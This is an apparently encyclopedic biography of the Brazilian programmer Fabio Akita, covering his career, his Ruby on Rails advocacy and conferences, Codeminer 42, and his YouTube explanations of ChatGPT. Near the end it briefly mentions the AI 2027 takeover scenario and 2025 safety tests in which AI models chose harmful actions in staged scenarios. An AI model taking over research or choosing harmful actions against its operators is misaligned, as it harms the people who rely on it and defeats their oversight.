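# Fabio Akita: programmer, Ruby on Rails organiser in Brazil and commentator on AI

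## Who Fabio Akita is, and the work before Rails

Fabio Akita is a Brazilian programmer and consultant in São Paulo, known mainly for promoting the web framework Ruby on Rails in Brazil. Akita also co-founded the outsourcing company Codeminer 42 and organised the conference Rubyconf Brasil from 2008 to 2016, according to the RubyEvents speaker profile *Fabio Akita*. Akita reached a wider audience through Akitando, a Portuguese-language YouTube channel on programming and computing. The channel ran from late 2018 to early 2024, judging by the dates in Akita's *Akitando News (codename The M.Akita Chronicles)* (2026), and passed 500,000 subscribers in mid-2025, according to Akita's *About*. Akita has also written the blog AkitaOnRails since April 2006. Its recent posts, such as those collected in Akita's *software engineering*, are largely about writing software with the help of AI.

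Yukihiro Matsumoto created the programming language Ruby in Japan in 1993. Ruby on Rails, or Rails, is a Ruby framework for building web applications quickly by following set conventions. David Heinemeier Hansson released it in mid-2004. It grew out of the products of his company, 37signals, as Akita (2006) told Brazilian readers in *Rails Manifesto*. The kind of AI Akita now writes about most is the large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.

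Akita had about sixteen years of paid programming experience before starting with Rails. The main record of those years is *AkitaOnRails, Retrospective 1985-2007*, a year-by-year account that Akita published on the blog in August 2007. Akita wrote it from memory and acknowledged being unsure of a date or two, but other posts about the same years mostly agree with it.

### BASIC on paper

Akita first programmed in 1987, using just enough BASIC to load games from cassette on a cousin's MSX, a home computer of the time. In 1988 Akita took a course in GW-BASIC, Microsoft's version of the language for PCs, but still had no computer and wrote the programs on paper. Akita's first PC came a year later, along with dBase III and Clipper, two tools for building the databases that small businesses wanted for customers or stock, with screens for entering the data. By 1990 Akita was doing odd jobs with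 an uncle who worked as a systems analyst, and building small systems in Clipper and in FoxPro, a rival product.

Akita read books about Assembly and C, the languages closest to the machine, but did not practise either. In the retrospective, Akita calls this a big mistake.

Around 1993, Akita took a portfolio of freehand drawings to the editor of a games magazine, who suggested learning to illustrate on a computer. Akita bought a thick manual for the drawing program CorelDraw that same day, returned a few weeks later with a new portfolio made entirely in it, and illustrated about six issues before stopping. Almost every later job in the retrospective follows the same pattern, with Akita learning an unfamiliar tool because someone needs work done that requires it.

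Akita paused only in 1994, to study for university entrance exams at least eight hours a day, seven days a week, with no second option in mind. Akita entered the University of São Paulo in 1995. First-semester coursework required Turbo Pascal and led Akita to write a graphics toolkit for Pascal, which Akita considered a first framework. The student internet account gave access only to a Unix terminal, so Akita had to learn Unix to get online. English was harder. Some classmates were good at it, but Akita was not, and most of what was worth reading about computers was in English.

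Akita has a computer science degree but has never emphasised it in public. According to Akita's summary in *Archives*, an April 2009 post concluded that a good college can speed up learning, but that disciplined people can also learn on their own.

### Web work in the boom and the crash

Akita began regular employment in the field in 1997, at a multimedia production house. He made interactive CD-ROMs and designed websites using Macromedia's Director and an early version of Flash, on a PC with 32 megabytes of memory. He remembered sleeping on the office floor while discs burned at double speed, which takes more than half an hour for a full disc.

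The move to the server side came in 1998. Until then Akita's websites had been pages that every visitor saw alike. With ASP, a Microsoft technology, the web server runs a small program each time somebody asks for a page, typically to fetch something from a database, and sends back the result. Akita did not enjoy it much but learned a lot of SQL, the language for querying databases. The next jobs changed the tools almost yearly:

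| Year | Tools the work required | What Akita took from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | ASP, SQL Server | SQL |
| 1999 | PHP, Perl, Apache on Linux | Regular expressions, network protocols |
| 2000 | Zope and Python | A first mention of Ruby, which Akita ignored |
| 2001 | ASP again, Visual Basic, DCOM | How to work within tight limits |

These were also the years of the dot-com bubble. Encyclopedia.pub dates the peak of the Nasdaq, an American stock index heavy in internet companies, to 10 March 2000, and the end of the crash to 9 October 2002. Online shops such as Pets.com and Webvan failed, and Cisco survived but lost 86% of its share price. Akita mentioned none of this in his 2007 retrospective, which describes the whole period as a series of tools and jobs.

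Akita returned to this period in episode 138 of Akitando, posted on 14 February 2023. Its title translates as "The start of my career during the bubble, 1997 to 2002, millennium bug, crash". The episode's tags include the tools named in the retrospective (Director, Flash, ASP, SQL Server, Zope, PHP and Apache), along with SAP and names from the period such as the internet provider PSINet and the free web host GeoCities. The two accounts, sixteen years apart, give the same outline of those years, though both rely on Akita's memory. The main change is that by 2023 Akita was presenting the start of that career as something that happened during a bubble.

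By then bubbles had become a regular subject for Akita. In a December 2017 post in his *Archives*, he compared Bitcoin with the dot-com companies. He argued that a technology may survive after its bubble bursts, and that a sensible person bets only what they can afford to lose. In the titles of two Akitando episodes, he asked whether the startup bubble would burst (June 2019) and whether it had (November 2022). He later applied the same comparison to AI.

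### Making SAP talk to other machines

In 2002 Akita became a consultant, a "hired gun" in the retrospective's words, whose clients needed to connect large systems that had not been designed to work together. In the retrospective, Akita gives only a practical reason for the change, that a job needed doing, and does not attribute it to the crash, though the timing might suggest a link.

The job was to integrate an ASP system with SAP R/3, then the main product of the German company SAP. Large firms used R/3 to run accounting, purchasing, stock and orders, so a web application had to go through it to show or change an order. It could do this with a remote function call, which runs a function inside R/3 from another machine and returns the result. These functions are written in ABAP, a language used only in SAP systems, so Akita had to learn it. Akita used a book that promised to teach ABAP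 in 24 hours, and reported that it took 48.

The rest was easier because Akita had spent the previous year on DCOM, Microsoft's method for letting a program on one computer call a component on another, and also knew the concepts of CORBA, a vendor-neutral standard for the same purpose. SAP's remote function calls were based on the same idea. The web work had taught Akita what can go wrong when programs on two machines depend on each other, and that knowledge applied to SAP's systems as well as Microsoft's.

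A job in 2003 required lower-level programming. Akita had to make a mobile phone exchange data with SAP systems and code the protocols by hand, specifying what each byte of a message meant. The phone side used iDEN, a Motorola mobile network technology that Akita found annoying to deal with. The work taught Akita a lasting lesson about byte order. A number above 255 does not fit in one byte. The number 1,000, for example, takes two, with the values 3 and 232, because 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. Some machines store the 3 first (big-endian) and others the 232 (little-endian). If one side sends in the first order and the other reads in the second, 1,000 arrives as 59,395, and nothing in the message shows the error. In ordinary business programming, other software handles byte order, but here Akita had to handle it directly, along with cryptography and authentication.

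Much of the remaining SAP work was in Java, on a new product called SAP Portal. Akita had no access to the source code of SAP's Java server, so he decompiled it into readable code to find out how it behaved. The retrospective calls the framework that came with the product lousy, and in 2004 Akita built a more productive one on top of it. In 2005 and 2006 he worked for telecommunications clients, using two more integration tools, Tuxedo and then webMethods.

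By this point Akita had little patience left for the industry's jargon. Vendors were selling "service-oriented architecture" as a new discipline, and he objected that people had been connecting systems since there were two computers to connect. He also complained that SAP specialists did not know webMethods, webMethods specialists knew little Java, and Java specialists knew neither of the other two, which he put down to a lack of will. That judgement is harsh, because a specialist may stay with SAP simply for the pay, which Akita elsewhere described as very good.

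### The problem and its limits

Akita stated the lesson of these experiences most clearly in the entry for 2001, which covers the return to Windows servers after two years of working with Linux tools. Programmers tend to treat such choices as loyalties, but Akita could not see why liking one system should mean trashing another. The job was always to "solve problems within the constraints I'm given, regardless of technology or platform". Akita also thought constraints were useful in themselves, because people learn to optimise when they have few resources and waste them when they have plenty.

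Akita's claim is that a programmer's preferences come after the client's problem and the system the client usually already has. Akita did not think all tools were equally good, and expressed firm opinions in the same retrospective on almost everything it names. Akita stayed with Delphi because Java's first toolkit for windows and buttons did not seem good enough, and the version-control program CVS never felt right.

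A case from Akita's August 2012 post on "legacy" systems, listed in Akita's *Archives*, illustrates the principle. A client had an old system in ASP and DCOM that was in trouble. Akita kept the code, though programmers usually want to rewrite such systems in something modern, and fixed it in two weeks. A new project followed. Akita chose the example, and some old systems can't be saved in two weeks, but it shows that following the principle means giving up the more enjoyable job of writing a new system.

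### Rails, and the break with Balance

Akita had heard of Ruby in 2000 but paid no attention to it. Rails caught Akita's interest in 2006, during the telecommunications work, and within the year Akita had started the blog and written a book about Rails. The early posts suggest why. *Rails Manifesto*, from April 2006, criticised J2EE, Sun Microsystems' Java platform for large business systems. J2EE applications needed long configuration files to specify how their parts connected. Rails replaced most of that configuration with conventions, so if programmers named things in the expected way, the framework connected them automatically. Akita had good reason to notice the difference, having spent 2004 building a usable layer over SAP's Java framework.

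Akita was then working for Balance, a small consultancy, and the relationship was ending. He described the break in June 2007, in *A Rant, Part II*, without naming the firm. In his August retrospective he named it and advised readers to run. He had been there five years, so he started in about 2002, which matches the retrospective.

The complaint was about money and who bears the risk. Akita invoiced the firm as an incorporated supplier and was not an employee. In Akita's account, a consultancy might pay a consultant R$50 an hour and charge the client up to R$100, and Akita had seen consultants who were paid less than R$40 billed at R$250. Akita thought the margin defensible as a kind of insurance premium, because in return the firm finds the projects, deals with the clients, and pays on the agreed date even when a client does not. A firm that pays late keeps the premium without providing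 the insurance. After a similar crisis in 2004, it happened again, and in May 2007 Akita, who had kept savings in cash for the purpose, decided to leave.

By the same account, the firm first responded by mentioning a termination penalty. It owed Akita more than six weeks of payments and offered to settle at R$1,000 a month from the end of July. All of this is Akita's side of a dispute, written in anger within weeks of the event.

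Akita's next job, at a company named Surgeworks, was the first that involved working on Rails full time. Looking back in August, Akita insisted that the hiring rested on the previous 22 years and that the year of Rails had mattered little. That fits Akita's creed about tools, but it perhaps understates the value of the Rails work. Akita had published a Rails book and had been blogging about Rails for more than a year, which showed employers something that a long list of SAP projects could not. Still, Akita was already warning readers against settling into Ruby, however likeable the language, and compared a programmer who does so to a cook who has spent ten years in the kitchen and knows only half a dozen dishes.

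## Spreading Ruby on Rails in Brazil, and founding Codeminer 42

By August 2007 Akita was working on Rails full time, which few other programmers in Brazil could do. The obstacle, Akita said that month, was that programmers would not learn Rails because there was no market for it, while companies ignored it because there were no programmers who knew it.

The deadlock was hard to break because each side was acting sensibly. Developers could find jobs with Java and C#, so spending months learning Rails was a gamble, and a company that built its website in Rails might find nobody to maintain it. Akita (2008) repeated the diagnosis the following April in *Interviewed by FiveRuns*, adding that adoption was still very slow and the press was ignoring it. In *Personal Dilemma*, the abstract of a 2011 talk for RubyKaigi, Japan's Ruby conference, Akita recalled his own choice, which was to move to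 the United States, stay in the Java market, or "create my own local market".

### Rails in Portuguese

Rails had reached Brazil before Akita took it up. According to *Rails Summit Latin America 2009* (2009), a post on the online Ruby course site RubyLearning, Hansson demonstrated an early version in 2005 at FISL, a free-software conference in Porto Alegre, when Brazil had virtually no Ruby community. By his later accounts, Akita first noticed the excitement about Rails that same year.

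The blog began on Blogspot as Balance on Rails, named after the consultancy where Akita then worked. In *Info Award Speeches Through Brazil My Year of 2008* (2008), he quoted what he called his first post, dated 26 April 2006, though the *Rails Manifesto* is dated 11 April. In the post, he warned that there was no Rails material in Portuguese, that convincing the market would be the hardest task, and that programmers would have to keep up their Java work while learning Rails.

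In the manifesto, Akita argued that J2EE was complicated because Sun had tried to solve every problem a large company might have, whereas web applications ought to be simple. Besides the conventions, he explained DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), the principle that a program should contain each piece of logic only once, so that a programmer can change it in one place. He also listed objections he was already hearing, including that Ruby was slow and that Java would never go away, and replied that people had said much the same about Java ten years earlier. That reply shows only that such objections can be wrong. By 2008 he had a better answer on speed, arguing that saving milliseconds doesn't help a web application that reaches the market six months late.

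Akita also used the blog to publish Portuguese translations of English material. Those Akita lists include Steve McConnell's article on technical debt (the extra work that shortcuts in code create later) and Martin Fowler's warning about teams that adopt the management method Scrum but neglect the quality of their code.

Akita's interviews gave readers access to people they could not easily meet. In *Chatting with Chad Fowler* (2007), Fowler, an organiser of the American Ruby conferences, recalled that the first had drawn 40 people and the fourth 64. The fifth, held after Rails appeared, sold out at 200. Fowler also said that until 2005 only a handful of programmers outside Japan had full-time paid work in Ruby. A shortage of Ruby jobs like Brazil's had therefore been normal almost everywhere two years earlier, and it could end quickly. Akita also interviewed people outside Ruby, including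 Adrian Holovaty, co-creator of Django, a comparable web framework for Python. He interviewed Holovaty on the last day of 2007 and then posted the transcript with a Portuguese translation, as Holovaty (2008) noted in *Interview at akitaonrails.com*. Akita's weekly podcast with the programmer Carlos Brando took the same approach, and *Free Rails 2.1 Book* (Pollack, 2008) recommended it to Portuguese-speaking developers on the official Rails site.

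Akita wrote the book, *Repensando a Web com Rails* ("Rethinking the Web with Rails"), in a month and a half in 2006, sleeping four hours a night, after setting out to read all of the Rails source code. His descriptions of its place among Rails books in Portuguese vary. In 2008 he said it was the only one. The biography for the 2011 talk dates it to 2007 and describes it as the first original one in Brazilian Portuguese, which allows for an earlier translation. His *About* page describes it more cautiously as "one of the first".

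### A large company moves first

A book can help programmers who already want to learn Rails, but it does little to persuade companies to hire them. Surgeworks, which hired Akita in June 2007, didn't depend on Brazilian demand for Rails because its clients were in the United States. Akita built up its small group of Rails programmers in Brazil, including Brando, Marcus Derencius, Rodrigo Kochenburger and Renato Carvalho.

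Akita then asked Locaweb, Brazil's largest web-hosting company, to sponsor a Rails event, and it offered him a job, as he recalled in *Signing off from Locaweb* (2010). The pay was the same as at Surgeworks. Akita wrote in *My Career* (2008) that he accepted because no really big company in Brazil had invested in Rails before. He expected Locaweb's reputation to make Rails credible, and training, books, customers and jobs to follow. A month earlier he had predicted that managers would not choose Rails on their own and that developers would have to persuade them from inside. At Locaweb he negotiated directly with the founder and chief executive, Gilberto Mautner.

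Akita started on 9 June 2008 with two tasks: to offer Rails on Locaweb's shared hosting, where many customers share one machine and its cost, and to organise Brazil's first big Rails conference. The company's hosting trial used mod_rails, an add-on that lets the Apache web server start and run Rails applications. RubyLearning (2008) reported that by September Locaweb offered Rails on all its Linux shared plans. A freelancer could now host a client's Rails site with a well-known Brazilian company.

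Akita also travelled to give talks. He counted 13 in 2008, to about 1,500 people, many of them students in small cities. The event in Xanxerê, in the west of Santa Catarina, was aimed at Java programmers, so he ran a Rails application on a Java server using JRuby, a version of Ruby for the Java platform. This meant a company could try Rails without replacing its servers. He told the audience that he would not promote Ruby by bashing its competitors, but in his year-end post he called people morons for repeating that Rails does not scale.

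### From RejectConf to Rubyconf Brasil

Akita organised his first event before he took the job at Locaweb. He named it RejectConf SP because in 2007 Ruby was the language that other programmers rejected, as he explained in *The Next 10 Years* (2016). For the larger events of 2008 and 2009 he chose the name Rails Summit Latin America. He reasoned that most people had not heard of Ruby but knew of Rails, partly because other programming communities were attacking it. By 2010 he thought the name Ruby could attract an audience. Akita reported in *What happened to Rails Summit Latin America?* (2010) that Ruby Central, the American organisation behind RubyConf, had authorised him to use the RubyConf name.

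The first Summit took less than four months to organise and had more than 20 speakers, 14 of them from abroad. Interpreters translated the talks as they happened. According to RubyLearning (2008), Locaweb sponsored the Summit and Hansson took part over a live internet link. A year later, in *Commence Planning*, Akita (2009) called the Summit the second-largest Rails conference in the world. He reported that small consultancies and a few startups were appearing in Brazil and that some large companies were beginning to adopt Rails.

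Cost was still an obstacle for programmers. One Brazilian blogger, who wrote about the Summit in *Rails Summit Latin America 2009 Rocks* (2009), had taken some Java colleagues to a talk on Rails in Rio de Janeiro a few weeks earlier. They liked Rails but decided they could not afford it. Rails is free, but the speaker had left them thinking they would need a Mac, and the cheapest MacBook Pro the blogger could find in Brazil cost $2,440.

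The price of a conference ticket fell from R$400 in 2009, according to the Ruby on Rails events calendar (2009), to R$150 in 2010. In *RubyConf Brazil is Coming up!*, Akita (2010) credited Locaweb's events team with cutting costs and set a goal of more than 700 people. The conference had passed that number by the time Akita wrote *RubyConf Brasil 2012* (2012). Nuno, an attendee from the software company Whitesmith, estimated attendance at the last edition under Akita in *RubyConf Brasil Overview*.

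| Year | Event | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | RejectConf SP | About 150 registered, fewer than 100 came | Akita |
| 2008 | Rails Summit Latin America | More than 500 | Akita |
| 2009 | Rails Summit Latin America | More than 550 | Akita |
| 2012 | Rubyconf Brasil | 750, plus at least 500 online | Akita |
| 2016 | Rubyconf Brasil | 500 to 700 | Nuno |

The start date of the series depends on which events are counted. The 2016 conference was the seventh Rubyconf Brasil, the ninth event with Locaweb and, counting RejectConf, Akita's tenth Ruby event in a row.

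Akita chose the programme alone because he thought that a public vote would favour celebrities and a committee would bring in politics. He also rejected blind selection, in which the organiser does not know who has proposed a talk, because he wanted the talks to fit together like a story. The method depended heavily on his taste, and he admitted to some mistakes. He also wrote that he had no contract, salary or share of profits from the conference and organised it in his own time. That is unlikely to be fully accurate for the first two years, when organising the Summit was part of his job at Locaweb.

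### Giving up the conference

On 24 September 2016 Akita announced from the stage that he would stop organising conferences about any single language or platform. He had not told Locaweb first, and wrote afterwards that he owed the company an apology. Registration had closed a couple of weeks early because the event was overbooked, so low attendance was not his reason for stopping.

Akita said he left because people had come to treat him and Ruby as the same thing. He had added the JavaScript system Node.js to the programme in 2010, iPhone programming in 2011 and the language Elixir in 2012, and by 2015 three of the five parallel tracks had nothing to do with Ruby. Yet whenever a known Rubyist spoke about another language, people took it as a sign that Ruby was losing ground. He summed up his reason for leaving as "I am not my favorite language", a public version of what he had written in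 2007 about putting the problem before the tool.

He kept the name AkitaOnRails, saying that "On Rails" had never referred to the framework and meant embracing constraints. That is hard to believe, because the name comes from a blog he started to promote Rails.

Akita's next conference, THE CONF, was a technical event held in Brazil but in English. RubyEvents dates it from 2017 and lists Akita as a former organiser. According to Akita, the 2018 edition received more than 100 proposals for 28 places and attracted over 300 people, but lost at least R$59,931, or roughly R$200 per attendee. He still considered it an investment.

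### Codeminer 42

Akita left Locaweb in March 2010 and by 2011 was working at Gonow Tecnologia, a São Paulo software house that had sponsored the 2009 Summit. More than 20 people there built Rails and mobile applications for clients. Gonow's finance director, Rodrigo Abilheira, left in September 2011 and co-founded Codeminer 42 with Akita that month, according to The Org's *Rodrigo Abilheira*.

According to the summary in his *#business*, Akita had withdrawn his earlier defence of democratic organisations shortly before, in April 2011. He had concluded that companies belong to their owners and that teams help carry out the strategy within set limits.

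Codeminer 42 began as a Ruby specialist for young startups. By 2014 it had almost 50 people, with headquarters in São Paulo and branches in Porto Alegre, Campinas and Natal, according to its own company profile. In November 2013 Akita complained about the rush to found nearly identical consumer startups. He argued that the better opportunities were in software for other businesses, which founders could not build without understanding how companies work.

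On its website, Codeminer42 now says it has more than 80 engineers and has served over 150 companies, including ESPN, Walmart and Shopify. It builds products and audits other companies' software, but its first offer is "vetted engineers". In February 2026, Akita described its speciality as team augmentation for American companies, which pay for Codeminer42's engineers to join their teams instead of recruiting programmers themselves. Akita still introduces himself as the firm's co-founder and mentions no management post there.

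Akita took no money from Rubyconf, but it was useful to his business because it advertised the kind of work his firm sold. Two of the firm's present partners gave their first talks there, according to Codeminer42's *What It Takes To Foster A Community Around Rails*. In 2008 Akita had pointed out that a company benefits when its engineers speak at events, because the audience remembers its name.

Codeminer's history also suggests that demand for Rails work in Brazil was only partly local, although Akita claimed in his 2011 abstract that he had succeeded in creating a local market. Some demand came from Brazilian companies such as Locaweb and the startups that Codeminer served in its early years. But Akita's first full-time Rails job depended on American clients, and Codeminer now specialises in serving them. This foreign demand gave Brazilian programmers a reason to learn Rails even when local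 companies did not.

### Akita's part in the spread of Rails

Other Brazilians were doing similar work, some of them earlier. Nando Vieira, who wrote the blog Simples Ideias, told Akita in *Palestrante Nando Vieira* (2009) that he had found Rails at version 0.13, when almost no blogs covered it in Portuguese. Brando translated a well-known introduction to Ruby and launched the Brazilian edition of the news site Ruby Inside, according to Akita's *Palestrante Carlos Brando* (2009). Brando also published a free 120-page book on Rails 2.1. José Valim contributed code to Rails and later created Elixir. Natal and Porto Alegre also hosted Rails conferences in 2009.

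Foreign visitors singled Akita out. In *RailsConf 2010*, written for the Uruguayan firm WyeWorks, Costa (2010) described him as "well known as a great evangelist" and noted that he interviewed important people at every conference. Nuno praised the organisation of the 2016 event and gave Akita's departure its own heading, "Sayōnara Akita". The Brazilian consultancy Plataformatec, in *Highlights of RubyConf Brazil 2016* (2016), called the event the biggest Ruby conference in Latin America. The American podcast Ruby Rogues had Akita back as a guest in October 2017. A post by GitHub, *Fork You*, is weaker evidence because it is only a captioned photograph from the 2008 Summit.

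These accounts are good evidence that Akita was prominent and that the conferences were large and well run, but they do not show how many programmers or companies took up Rails because of him. Some growth in Brazil was likely anyway, since Rails was growing quickly elsewhere. By Codeminer42's figures, attendance at the American RailsConf rose from between 400 and 600 at the first edition to about 1,800 in 2008. The clearest evidence of Akita's own influence is at Locaweb, where a request for sponsorship led within months to cheap Rails hosting and a conference for 500 people, though much of that story comes from Akita.

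By 2017 Akita was defending Rails against the charge that it was dead. The charge could do damage, because programmers who believe it stop learning Rails, and companies then struggle to hire Rails developers. In a post of 3 August 2017, which he lists in *Tag* as "Why it is just lazy to bad-mouth Ruby on Rails", Akita conceded that Rails no longer led the market. He argued, according to his own summary, that its legacy had helped make Git, continuous testing and cloud hosting normal in web development. GitHub's founders did build their site with Rails, which supports part of this, but Java programmers were already writing automated tests before Rails existed. Rails' past influence on the web also gave a company choosing a framework in 2017 little reason to pick it.

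## The Akitando channel and the first explanations of ChatGPT

When Akita gave up Rubyconf Brasil in 2016, he complained that people identified him with a single language. The YouTube channel he started two years later dealt largely with knowledge that stays useful when a programmer changes tools. Episode 43 was about how a server handles many tasks at once, and episode 136 compared Python, Java, Rust and other languages. On his *About* page, Akita calls the channel timeless and says it holds everything a programmer needs for a "bubble-proof" career.

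On the same page he ties the channel's start to Covid-19, which would mean 2020, but the late-2018 date in Akita's February 2026 note is correct. His blog lists episode 43 under 13 March 2019, about a year before the pandemic, and he posted reference links for episode 66 that November. If the numbering has no gaps, he made about 40 episodes in the first six months, then slowed to fewer than two a month between September 2020 and December 2023.

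The episodes were long. Episode 135 runs about 39 minutes in ten titled chapters, and its description links to technical documentation, a podcast version and a transcript on AkitaOnRails. Akita says he has never accepted sponsorship or made paid content, which would rule out payment from AI companies for what he said about their products. He did have a business interest in whether AI would replace programmers, a question he discussed on the channel, because Codeminer 42 sells programmers' work.

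Akita stopped making videos in early 2024 because, he says, he had finished what he wanted to share. The channel kept growing, probably helped by his podcast appearances in 2024 and 2025, and passed 500,000 subscribers more than a year after he stopped. The Ruby Rogues episode *Navigating the Changing Tech Landscape with Fabio Akita* introduced him as the owner of a successful channel on programming techniques.

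### Recommendation systems first

The channel began covering AI through the topic of social networks. In September 2020 Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former employees of companies such as Google and Facebook describe how social platforms manipulate behaviour. Many of them had designed those methods, as Karhawi and Ramos (2023) point out in *Por uma literacia algorítmica*. Akita responded the same month with episode 84. According to his summary, he explained machine learning and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and gave the film five out of ten. He thought critical thinking mattered more than blaming the tools. That is sound advice, but it is hard to follow on a social network, where users see only their own feeds and can't tell what the system has left out.

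In April 2023, in episode 140, Akita examined the recommendation code that Twitter had just published and used it to teach graphs, in the mathematical sense of points joined by links. On Twitter, the points can be accounts and posts, and the links can be follows and likes. He also covered PageRank, Google's method of ranking a page by the links it receives from other well-ranked pages, and GraphJet, Twitter's software for searching such graphs quickly. He found that the published code did not compile because essential files were missing, and that it covered only part of the system Twitter ran.

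### ChatGPT and the upload form

By then Akita had already made an episode about ChatGPT. His blog lists episode 135, whose title translates as "Can ChatGPT replace you? Understanding asynchronous jobs", under 5 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The details below come from Video Highlight's *ChatGPT Consegue te Substituir?*, a machine-made summary that is more reliable for the episode's outline than for Akita's wording.

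Akita tested ChatGPT on an ordinary task, a web page where users upload a picture. Beginners usually send the file through the application's own server. A large photo then ties up that server while it uploads, and if the site runs on several servers, the others cannot see the saved file. Akita therefore asked for a form that sends the picture straight to S3, Amazon's storage service, through a temporary address that expires after, say, 60 seconds. ChatGPT wrote the form and added a progress bar when he asked for one.

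He next asked ChatGPT for code to crop each picture to a square. In his example, the original takes 60 megabytes of memory, the cropped version 50 and the final file 5, for a total of 115 megabytes per user. If 100 people upload at once, the originals alone fill 6 gigabytes. The solution is for the web server to add each task to a queue and respond to the user immediately, while a separate machine processes the tasks at a pace it can sustain. ChatGPT wrote that code too, using a queue library called Bull.

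So ChatGPT could write every piece, but Akita had to know which pieces to ask for. He concluded that it might replace lazy or inexperienced programmers, but would not replace skilled senior ones for many years. He liked it for mundane work if an expert checked the output, because its wrong answers could sound completely confident. His argument about senior programmers depended on ChatGPT's tendency at the time to give the simplest answer to the question asked. The argument would be weaker if a model's answers included questions about how many users to expect, or unprompted warnings about memory.

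### How a model picks the next word

Interest in AI was growing quickly on Brazilian YouTube, mainly because of ChatGPT. PUC-Rio (2023), the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro, studied the subject up to July of that year and found that views peaked that month at almost 11 million. The largest group of channels, with 94 million views, mixed debate about AI's effects on society with comic short videos. Tutorials on particular tools had 75 million views, and a group mainly about music production had 26 million.

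Akita posted episode 142 on 19 June 2023, just before that peak. Its title translates as "Understanding HOW ChatGPT works: running your own AI", and in it he ran a model called Vicuna 30B on his own machine. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, but anyone with suitable hardware could download Vicuna and run it at home. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how its developers made a smaller version by further training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared. The training cost about $300. The paper reports that this version reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but calls the comparison "fun and non-scientific" because another model, GPT-4, did the judging.

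The 30B stands for roughly 30 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each they take up 60 gigabytes, more than a home graphics card could hold in 2023. Home users commonly round each weight to half a byte, which cuts the total to about 15 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

Akita's summary of the episode is only a few lines long, but he later explained the same process in *RANT* (2026). He wrote that the way language models work has not changed since 2022. The program runs the user's text through huge tables of weights to compute a probability for each token that might come next. It draws one token from a small group of likely ones, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. Evan Morikawa, who led the engineering team behind ChatGPT, described the same loop in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?*

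Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Candidate | Probability among all tokens | Probability among these three | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| floor | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| roof | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 to 1 |

The three candidates together have a probability of 0.80, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The program discards the rest and divides each of the three probabilities by 0.80, so that they add up to 1. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the next word is "floor", even though "sofa" was more likely. The text is now "The cat slept on the floor", and the program repeats the process to find what follows "floor". Because the draw is random, the same question can get different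 answers.

The hard part is producing good probabilities. Akita puts Markov chains at the simple end of text generators and transformers at the complicated end. A basic Markov chain only counts which words have followed the last one, so here its prediction would depend only on "the", which almost any noun can follow. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Vicuna, uses all the text it has been given. At each position, it calculates how much every earlier token matters and combines their information in that proportion. "Cat" and "slept" both make "sofa" more likely. If the sentence had begun with a sailor, "deck" would probably have been more likely.

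Akita also explained two limits, context and computation. A model can only take in a fixed amount of text at once, called its context. For the original LLaMA this was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, and anything earlier in a longer conversation had no effect on the answer. The model also has to repeat its calculation for every token. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so a 500-token answer takes around 30 trillion. In January Akita had already argued that ChatGPT was too expensive to serve billions of people without a lot more optimisation.

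Akita used an older program, Eliza, to explain why ChatGPT's output seems so human. Eliza, from 1966, turned a person's words back into questions. *ChatGPT, MariTalk e outros agentes de conversação* (2023), a chapter in a Brazilian textbook on language processing, gives the example of someone typing that they had not eaten and Eliza asking how long they had not been eating. When it found nothing to work with, the chapter says, it replied with a word such as "interesting". Akita said that Eliza had passed the Turing test without any AI. This overstates what Eliza did, because in Turing's test a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, while Eliza's users were mostly chatting. But some of them credited it with understanding, and Akita's point was that people do this very easily.

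Akita concluded that the models of the day were a useful aid, but were not AGI and did not replace programmers. This was accurate in mid-2023, but it does not follow from the mechanism alone. Choosing one token at a time does not determine how much a model can work out before each choice, so later models could get much better at programming while still choosing tokens in the same way.

### Sixteen languages in sixteen days

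Three months later Akita took part in the Rinha de Backend, or "backend cockfight", a Brazilian contest in which programmers pit languages and frameworks against each other. Noriller's *Backend Cockfight 2024 Q1* explains that the aim of the first edition, in August 2023, was to handle as much load as possible in a stress test. Noriller thought the most valuable result was the *gambiarras*, the fixes that people improvised along the way.

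In episode 145, posted on 20 September, Akita described writing code for the contest in 16 languages in 16 days. His tags for the episode include Rust, Go, C#, PHP, Python and Ruby, and the less common Nim and V. He also published a Rails version under his GitHub name, akitaonrails, with instructions for running the stress test on a small rented server with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. He was still making episodes about the contest in December.

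In 2026 Akita told readers that he had been writing code with AI since early 2023, and asked how else they thought he had managed 16 languages in 16 days. He had tagged episodes 135 and 142 with ChatGPT but gave episode 145 no tag referring to AI, so viewers could easily have missed any use of AI. The claim is still plausible, because he had shown ChatGPT writing code for him in January. The contest also suited ChatGPT, since the service had to do the same job in every language and only the syntax and libraries changed. A programmer who already knew what the program should do could check the result by running the stress test.

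### The podcasts and the clips

In 2024 and 2025, after the channel ended, Akita reached a general audience through interview podcasts, including Flow and Inteligência Ltda. The account of these interviews below is his own, written in February 2026 for people who accused him of changing sides.

He says he opened on Flow by attacking the hysteria over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. He also dismissed as nonsense the suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was very close to AGI. He called stories about AI systems plotting to kill their owners "fanfics". That is too dismissive if he meant the safety tests that AI companies published in 2025, in which models did choose harmful actions, though in scenarios staged by researchers. He then spent hours on the history of the technology and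 next-token prediction, and argued that AGI would need a breakthrough nobody had yet made.

Akita's best-known line is "Your hype about AI is inversely proportional to your knowledge of AI". He says he was aiming at startup founders who can't program but release AI-written code anyway, and at companies that had already dismissed their programmers. His example was Tea, an app whose user database had been open to anyone on the internet, although he offered no evidence that AI had written its code. The line describes some people well, but it fails as a general rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had worked at OpenAI, and many people who build these models expect a great deal from them.

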